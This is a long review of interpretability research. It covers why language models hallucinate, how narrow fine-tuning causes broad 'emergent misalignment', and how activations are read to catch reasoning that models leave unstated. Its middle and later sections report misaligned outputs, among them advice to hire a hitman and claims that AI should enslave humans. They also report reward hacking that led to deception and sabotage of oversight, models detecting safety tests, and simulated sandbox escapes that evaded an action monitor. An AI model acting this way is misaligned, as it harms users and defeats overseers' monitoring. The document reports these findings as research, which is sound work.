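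The circuit mattered, because a network trained on the same number of components from outside it averaged only about 69%. But HaMI, a rival method that uses a model's full activations, averaged about 79%, so using the circuit added only about two points. On two benchmarks absent from its training, the circuit-based network beat the sign of Δ by an average of 6.9 points. These tests included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

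Most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Half of the test questions had answers, so the accuracy figures imply that false answers fell much less, from about 30% to about 24%. A stricter threshold would prevent more false answers but also cause more refusals. Still, the result weakens the claim that models hallucinate despite having a correct signal. For most of the questions the models wrongly answered, even a network trained to detect that signal didn't find enough of it to abstain.

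The gain was also largest on KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 92.3%. On SQuAD 2.0, accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 74.5%. Questions about unsolved problems may be easier to recognise from their wording than questions whose answer is missing from a passage.

The two cases that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail are less clear than the averages. In one, a KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B said yes, which is a fairly sensible reply even if researchers haven't settled the matter. One MLP layer contributed +8.27 to a Δ of +7.94, so without its direct contribution Δ would have been slightly negative.

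The other question, from SQuAD 2.0, is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The passage says that many of Labour's did not, and Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The benchmark counts this as a hallucination, although the reply corrected the question's false premise. The components in the circuit contributed 5.22 towards abstaining and the rest of the model contributed about 6.6 towards answering, so whatever decided the outcome was outside the circuit.

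### Mistaken familiarity or an ignored warning

The two explanations, familiarity and a weak warning, require different fixes. If Claude answers because Karpathy's name is familiar, it needs a better way to detect whether it has the information about his papers. Strengthening its "can't answer" features would make it decline more questions about Jordan too. If the model already correctly detects that it lacks the answer, strengthening that signal's effect on the output could be enough.

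The evidence doesn't settle which mechanism is more common, partly because the studies used different kinds of questions. Lindsey and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues asked about named people and things. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions involve familiar names, such as Labour, and depend on whether a passage contains the answer. That is closer to the problem of a web agent that invents a page element. Both mechanisms could also operate together: a familiar name could create the early lead, and a later check of the question could fail to reverse it.

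An experiment could separate the two explanations for questions about named people. Researchers would choose people about whom a model knows some facts but not others, then measure the familiarity features, the "can't answer" features and Δ on every question. If mistaken familiarity is the main cause, the "can't answer" features should be weak on false answers, as they were for Karpathy. If other components are outweighing the "can't answer" features, those features should be about as active on false answers as on correct refusals.

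Some false answers fit neither account, because the model knows the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity should lead to Enrico Fermi, not Albert Einstein. Across 2,925 questions and eight model settings, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Models still made many errors even when they answered separate questions about the same facts correctly.

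Hu and colleagues think a common association, such as relativity with Einstein, can override the rarer fact that the question requires. They tested only behaviour, so they didn't observe this happening inside a model. The failure resembles the one on the two-hop questions about "Imagine", and saying "I don't know" would be the wrong way to fix it.

### What training rewards

The circuit studies try to explain why a model answers one question and declines another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked instead why training produces models that guess at all. They developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

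In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, and a person's birthday may appear only once in the training text, or never. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that the rate of hallucination should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This fits Claude's guess that Michael Batkin plays pickleball.

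Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess that is very unlikely to be right therefore raises the model's expected score. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

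Preference training may add to the problem. In this stage, people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when

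p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 received SimpleQA questions with rules equivalent to several such penalties. They abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

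OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can always abstain. That is true in principle, but the model has to recognize which questions to decline. Nguyen and colleagues' models had learned to decline, but they also declined many questions that had answers, which a reward for guessing doesn't easily explain.

The incentive account and the circuit accounts can both be true. Training could reward guessing, and the resulting model could guess because a familiar name suppresses its "can't answer" features. Researchers could study the connection by training two copies of a model with different penalties for errors. If the higher penalty only made the model more cautious, Δ should fall by a similar amount on all questions and its AUROC should stay about the same. A higher AUROC would mean the model had also become better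 at recognising which questions it could answer.

### Is a false answer harder to leave than to enter?

All of these measurements concern the start of a response. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, claims that a model can easily start a false answer but then has difficulty recovering from it.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and 61 prompts. Akarlar generated 20 continuations of each prompt with some randomness. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were false. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, for instance, the model sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon", the country's largest city. Comparing correct and false continuations of the same prompt is a good design, because differences in the question can't explain the result.

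Akarlar then patched activations between correct and false continuations, one layer at a time, just after the first generated token. Patching from a false run into a correct one made the correct run false most often at layer 20, in 87.5% of trials. Patching in the other direction corrected the false run most often at layer 24, in 33.3% of trials. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% for making a correct run false and 16.0% for correcting a false one.

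The difference is large, but there are three reasons to doubt the explanation. The first is that any disturbance that made the model start afresh would usually produce a bad answer. When Akarlar generated new continuations without a patch, only 10.4% were correct, and the rest were false or unclear. Akarlar tested whether unrelated patches could repair false answers, but reports no such control for patches that spoil correct ones.

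Each rate also comes from only 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the 33.3% repair rate runs from about 18% to 53%. Akarlar also chose the best of 28 layers without correcting for the number of comparisons.

The results also varied between experiments with the same settings. In four experiments, the repair rate for a single patch at layer 20 was 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that escape needs sustained intervention, because the rate rose from 12.5% with one patch to 33.3% with four in a row. But a single patch had reached 33.3% in another experiment.

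A simpler explanation, that the model is continuing its own text, would account for some of the early commitment. Once it has written "Yangon", a sentence about Yangon is likely to follow. Akarlar acknowledges that the first different token changes the input to every later step. A stronger test would use prompts that the model gets right about half the time, so that a restart would be as likely to help as to hurt. It would also run the same controls in both directions.

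## Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The errors described so far each affect one kind of task, such as closing a bracket or recalling a fact, but training on one task can also cause failures in many others. If developers fine-tune a chat model on code with security holes, it may start recommending crimes to people who never mentioned code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful, illegal or hostile to people in ways the developers didn't intend.

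Companies often fine-tune models for narrow purposes, and they can't test every question a user might ask. Understanding how training generalises is one of the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Researchers want to know what changes inside a model when training on code also affects its advice on marriage or money.

### Six thousand insecure answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an experiment that the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer contained only code with a security vulnerability, with no comments or warnings. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

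The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. One answer suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman, and another said AI should enslave humans. A second model judged the answers and filtered out incoherent ones.

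The 20% rate is not typical, because the researchers had selected the eight questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model, by contrast, still refused most such requests. In the most informative control, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

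The journal version reports a higher rate, about 50%, for the newer GPT-4.1. It also reports that training on number sequences from a model told to be evil caused misalignment, mostly when the researchers asked questions in a format close to the training data. A base model, which had no safety training, became misaligned too. But it answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart.

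### Comparing GPT-4o before and after

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change. They worked at OpenAI and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Each of these datasets made the model broadly misaligned. They then compared the models using an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary text:

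1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and measured each feature's average activity.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most.
3. They steered the original model towards each feature to see whether this caused misalignment, and steered fine-tuned models away from it to see whether this reduced misalignment.
4. They read the texts that most activated the features with the strongest effects.

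They ended up with ten features. The most powerful one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. A persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can imitate. Strengthening the feature made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from the aligned ones.

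Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, strengthening a malicious or careless character helps it predict the examples, because such a character is more likely to give that advice. But the same character also gives bad advice on other subjects.

Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mixture of bad behaviour.

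Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. The researchers also steered versions of the models fine-tuned on harmless answers. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature, which they labelled "harmful jailbreak persona", raised the misalignment rate to 62%.

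The replication also shows that a change in a feature's activity is, on its own, weak evidence that the feature causes misalignment. Of 126 features chosen because their descriptions sounded relevant, only about a fifth caused misalignment, though randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never did. How much a feature's activity had increased did not predict its effect when steered. A feature's power to cause misalignment also did not predict its power to suppress it, and the strongest features in two of the models failed to repair fine-tuned versions across all three subjects.

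### Do different bad lessons change the same thing?

A simpler account involves only one direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from the average activations of each fine-tuned model. Models trained on different bad advice had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Intervening with one model's direction also reduced misalignment in another.

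Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also rely on the same attention heads. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they patched each of 368 fine-tuned heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the model's activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

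They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the heads contribute, though the test used only nine prompts. It doesn't show where the harmful change began, because a head's output also changes when its input from earlier layers changes. All three versions started from the same model, so the shared positions may not recur in other models or even in new training runs.

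The datasets also had the same format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions across formats. They rewrote some advice as code without changing its content, and also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Training sets compared | Model | Average cosine similarity |
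|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

The advice and insecure-code models did not share a direction, even though both became misaligned. Li and colleagues also tried to repair the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Removing random directions would show how much of that rise came from general damage to the model. Whatever the cause of the rise, the result rules out a single direction whose removal repairs every emergently misaligned model.

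### Closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues propose that the bad behaviour spreads according to how similar a new prompt is to the training prompts. They measured similarity inside the model *before* fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity(prompt's activations, average activations of the training prompts)

The study used 822 chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was close to zero for the same models before fine-tuning.

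The figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, the prompts closer to the training data also tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. This wasn't a clear problem for insecure code. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

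Li and colleagues use the same measure to argue against the persona account. When they told unmodified models to act evil, the models became misaligned, but on average distance had almost no correlation with how harmful the answers were. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply turn on an evil character everywhere. It could still turn one on more strongly for some prompts than for others, which would fit both the distance and steering results. Distance helps predict which prompts a model will misbehave on, but it doesn't identify the components that produce the behaviour. It also failed to predict the effect of adding random tokens to the end of a prompt, which often changed the answers a great deal.

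### Why the general lesson may be easier to learn

It isn't obvious why training should strengthen a general tendency at all, since a model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the general change could win. Suppose training can adjust two quantities: *g*, the strength of a general "reckless adviser" direction, and *n*, a tendency to give bad answers only to medical questions. Their effects on the logit of a bad answer are:

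- medical question: 3g + n
- any other question: 3g

The factor of 3 reflects a general direction that is already well developed in the model, so a small change in *g* has a large effect. Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its effect, so a step that raises *n* by 0.1 raises *g* by 0.3. The logit on medical questions then goes up by 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. The 0.9 that comes from *g* also applies to questions about marriage. Training doesn't correct this, because every example is medical.

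Soligo and colleagues made an argument of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they argue that the broad solution is easier for the optimiser than the narrow one.

For this to work, the general direction has to exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf tested that in Qwen2.5-14B by giving the model the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this separately for four subjects, including code, and found a small set of directions for each. The four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would, and most of what they shared was distinct from writing style.

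Less evidence supports the idea that fine-tuning on insecure code immediately favours these directions. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would affect the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code increased this preference more than the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect. Ordinary chat data had a larger effect than insecure code. After 375 steps, the model trained on the teaching material was, if anything, slightly more misaligned than the one trained on insecure code, the reverse of the original finding.

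Nadaf also tested whether the model could move along the general directions with little harm to its existing abilities, which would be another reason for the broad change to be easy. Instead, the loss curved about seven times as steeply along the persona directions as along random ones. This may still fit the calculation above, which assumes that small changes to the general direction have large effects.

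### Did training work through these directions?

Steering shows that a direction can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning used it. Blocking the direction during training is a better test.

Nadaf removed the persona directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, and in a separate experiment added them to the original model.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
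| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added strongly | 45.4% |

Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. The model may rely on these directions to become misaligned, but then have other ways to produce the misaligned behaviour. Removal after training may also be a weaker intervention.

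The 0% result is less impressive than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it may not have learned anything to generalise. Nadaf acknowledges this and notes that the scores for the narrow task and broad misalignment weren't fully independent.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, largely avoided it. They found SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, then added a penalty to the training loss:

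total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of squared harmful changes in the selected features)

The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction from its value in the original model, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The researchers selected features using bad financial advice and tested the penalty on six training subjects. At one setting, it cut broad misalignment by an average of 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4% in relative terms. Much of the broad misalignment must therefore have been avoidable, since the models still learned to give bad advice in one field.

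When training continued for much longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty. Activation patching suggested that the model had started to use other features or layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that misalignment requires one particular direction. But not all directions work equally well, or blocking a few features would have made little difference at the start. Training probably produces misalignment most easily through the selected features, and can produce it through others if it continues long enough with those blocked.

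How researchers block a direction also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during training. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the push. They ran each condition only once, but the result is a reason to test a successful steering vector further before using it as a training constraint.

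### When the training signal is a reward

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate written answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers about health, law, cars or code. The model became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became even more misaligned.

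This supports the idea that the general change is easy to find. A score contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so the model probably drew on something it had already learned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or another character. That fits the persona account, although the main evidence from features and steering came from GPT-4o.

Reward hacking is a more realistic problem than a grader that rewards bad advice. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by exploiting a weakness in the tests for its code. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 standard prompts. Even so, the toxic persona feature was more active than before training. This suggests that the internal change partly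 carries over to reward hacking, though the openly villainous answers may not appear.

Anthropic found a related problem in reinforcement learning on its own production tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as persisting only in some contexts after further training on human feedback. The result is important evidence that the behaviour can arise outside toy datasets, but it doesn't show that the same persona features were responsible. None of these studies has traced an incident with a deployed agent to such a change.

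### How much good data repairs a model?

Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after it had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, left 0.5% misaligned. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so it had apparently lost the broad misalignment more completely than the habit of writing insecure code.

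Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a simpler difference in the data, the length of the answers, can produce a similar result. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. In their initial experiment, about 40 safe examples greatly reduced misalignment, and later training on risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They also found that sudden turns in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, didn't consistently match changes in behaviour.

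This doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, which used different data and a much larger model, but it means the number of examples needed to repair a model varies.

A more serious problem is that a repaired model may still misbehave, but only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked them to fill in a Python template, as the original training data had.

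Mixing good and bad examples from the start had the same weakness. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the template. In another test, the researchers trained it on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a *fishing* trip were misaligned. In the earlier calculation, the good examples penalise the general change, so the model learns when to apply it.

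Inoculation prompting had a similar problem. The method adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the behaviour is weaker evidence about the model's character. Anthropic has used it to train its own models. In these experiments, however, the instruction became a trigger for misalignment, and so did harmless prompts with a similar form. Even GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching became misaligned when a prompt mentioned educational purposes. This control therefore isolated malicious intent less well than it had seemed to.

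### Screening the data instead

Developers might do better to find bad examples before training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They compared a model's activations after instructions to be evil with those after instructions to be kind, and used the difference as a direction for evil. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, the shift along such a direction during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model later showed. Developers can also project training data onto the direction and examine suspicious datasets before using them.

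A document with a high score may still be harmless to train on. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features they had used to cause misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even when the researchers reformatted them as questions and answers with little change to the text. But when another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, training on those led to misalignment in up to 10.8% of answers. Either the format or the style of model-written text seems to matter, and a filter based only on the features would remove a lot of harmless fiction.

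Features may be more useful for checking a model after training. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still showed 0% misalignment on their behavioural test. They treated this as an early warning, since misalignment appeared at higher shares of bad data. Dubiński and colleagues later found that 5% insecure code was enough to cause misalignment when a prompt asked for an answer as a Python string. The feature may therefore have detected a problem already present that the standard questions missed. Researchers could check this by measuring the feature and the model's behaviour on the same questions, with and without the Python format.

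## Misbehaviour that the model does not put into words

In the fine-tuning experiments, a feature could become more active while a standard test still found no bad behaviour. A related problem can arise with a single action, as when an agent might insert a bug into a program and then report it as a discovery, with nothing in its written reasoning to explain why. Researchers want to know what the model represented when it acted. They call a state unverbalised if it is present in the activations but not in anything the model writes.

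As with a probe, detecting such a state doesn't show that it affected the model's action. To explain the action, a researcher must also find the computation that led to it and test that computation by intervening on it.

### Why written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide

Developers often use one model to monitor another's actions and sometimes its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier study, found that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

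The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tracked this in tests of new models before release. For the institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported in December that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, gave some of the figures:

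- Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

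The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. These tests measure ability and don't show how often a deployed model keeps a plan out of its reasoning, but a model that can silently do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics can probably weigh up a plan the same way.

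Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one AISI test. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognise a test too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. Lindsey's December update from Anthropic cited the declining value of written reasoning as a reason to monitor activations.

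### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a vector of activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. It works like this:

1. The researchers take a vector from the residual stream, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
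2. They insert it in place of a token in a prompt that asks for a description. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, writes a few short passages in response.
3. A second copy, cut off at the layer the vector came from, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the vector. This is the reconstructor.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

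The score is the share of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

Guessing the average vector every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of text extracts. The prompt for these summaries asks Opus what a language model must be "thinking about" where the extract ends, so an NLA learns to describe a model's thoughts partly from another model's guesses. The researchers admit that this introduces unknown biases.

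The two copies could still have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information. On five tests where the researchers could predict what a vector should contain, the descriptions also became more informative over the course of training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

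The main known error of NLAs is confabulation. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such false claims were common and didn't become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these errors only for claims about the input text. An NLA's claim that the model suspects a trick, for example, can't be checked against any passage. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer something that the vector doesn't contain. It also writes about 500 tokens per vector, which makes it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript.

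### The words a model is disposed to say

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons, is cheaper and produces a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented it in July, also at Anthropic. They prepare it once for each layer and can then apply it to any vector from that layer:

1. They run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts. Using gradients, they calculate how a small change to the vector at one position would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones.
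2. They average these effects over positions and texts, which gives one matrix, J, for the layer.
3. To read a vector h, they multiply it by J and convert the result into word scores with W, the matrix the model itself uses to produce logits:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The averaging separates what a vector represents from how the model is using it. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", changing the model's representation of a spider would mostly affect the logit of "8". Averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, the same representation should mostly make the model more likely to say "spider". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly, which works well only in later layers.

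On this prompt, the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8". They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing replacements at random from the same category. The model gave the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

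The direction for "ant" might already partly encode the answer "6", which would make the result trivial. So the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer. These experiments give broader evidence for latent two-step reasoning than the single swap from Texas to California.

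The researchers define a vector's J-space component as the part that a few J-lens directions can express, and this part is small. In another experiment, they represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations from many prompts, then split that representation in two.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match (90 questions) |
|---|---|
| The J-space component, about 10–15% of the variance | 61% |
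| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space component held fixed | 6% |

An NLA's description could account for 80% of the variance in a vector and still leave out the small part that determines the model's conclusion.

The lens also has flaws. It can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Readings from the first third of the model are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the problem to positions with very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's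 reasoning.

A more serious limit for oversight is that some computations bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens on both tasks but affected only the first. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

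### Is the J-space a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited room, where many other processes can use it.

Gurnee and colleagues found several similarities in Claude. Only about 25 J-lens directions were meaningfully active at once. MLP layers amplified J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. Suppressing the ten most active directions at each position across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The researchers compare only functions and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

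In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who have long worked on global workspace theory, describe several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Their commentary isn't a fully independent check, because they discussed the work with Lindsey while Anthropic was still revising it, partly in response to their questions.

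One objection is that the brain's workspace sends information back to the specialised processes through loops, whereas a transformer processes each token once, from the first layer to the last. A transformer also has no clearly separate processes that compete for access. Gurnee and colleagues accept both points, but they found that when they blended the inputs for two countries, the middle layers switched sharply from one country to the other instead of representing a mixture. This resembles the sudden "ignition" that the theory predicts, but they don't know whether it is the same kind of competition.

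The division between flexible and automatic tasks is also partly circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic tasks in a language model could be defined as those that don't depend on the J-space. If so, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space is true by definition. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will need it, and a rule that could would be a much better test of the theory.

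*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the Hugging Face website, questions what is new, since earlier work had already traced hidden reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The swaps are a reasonable answer because they show that a small, readable part of the activations has most of the effect on these questions. An auditor can use that result even if the comparison with the brain is wrong.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

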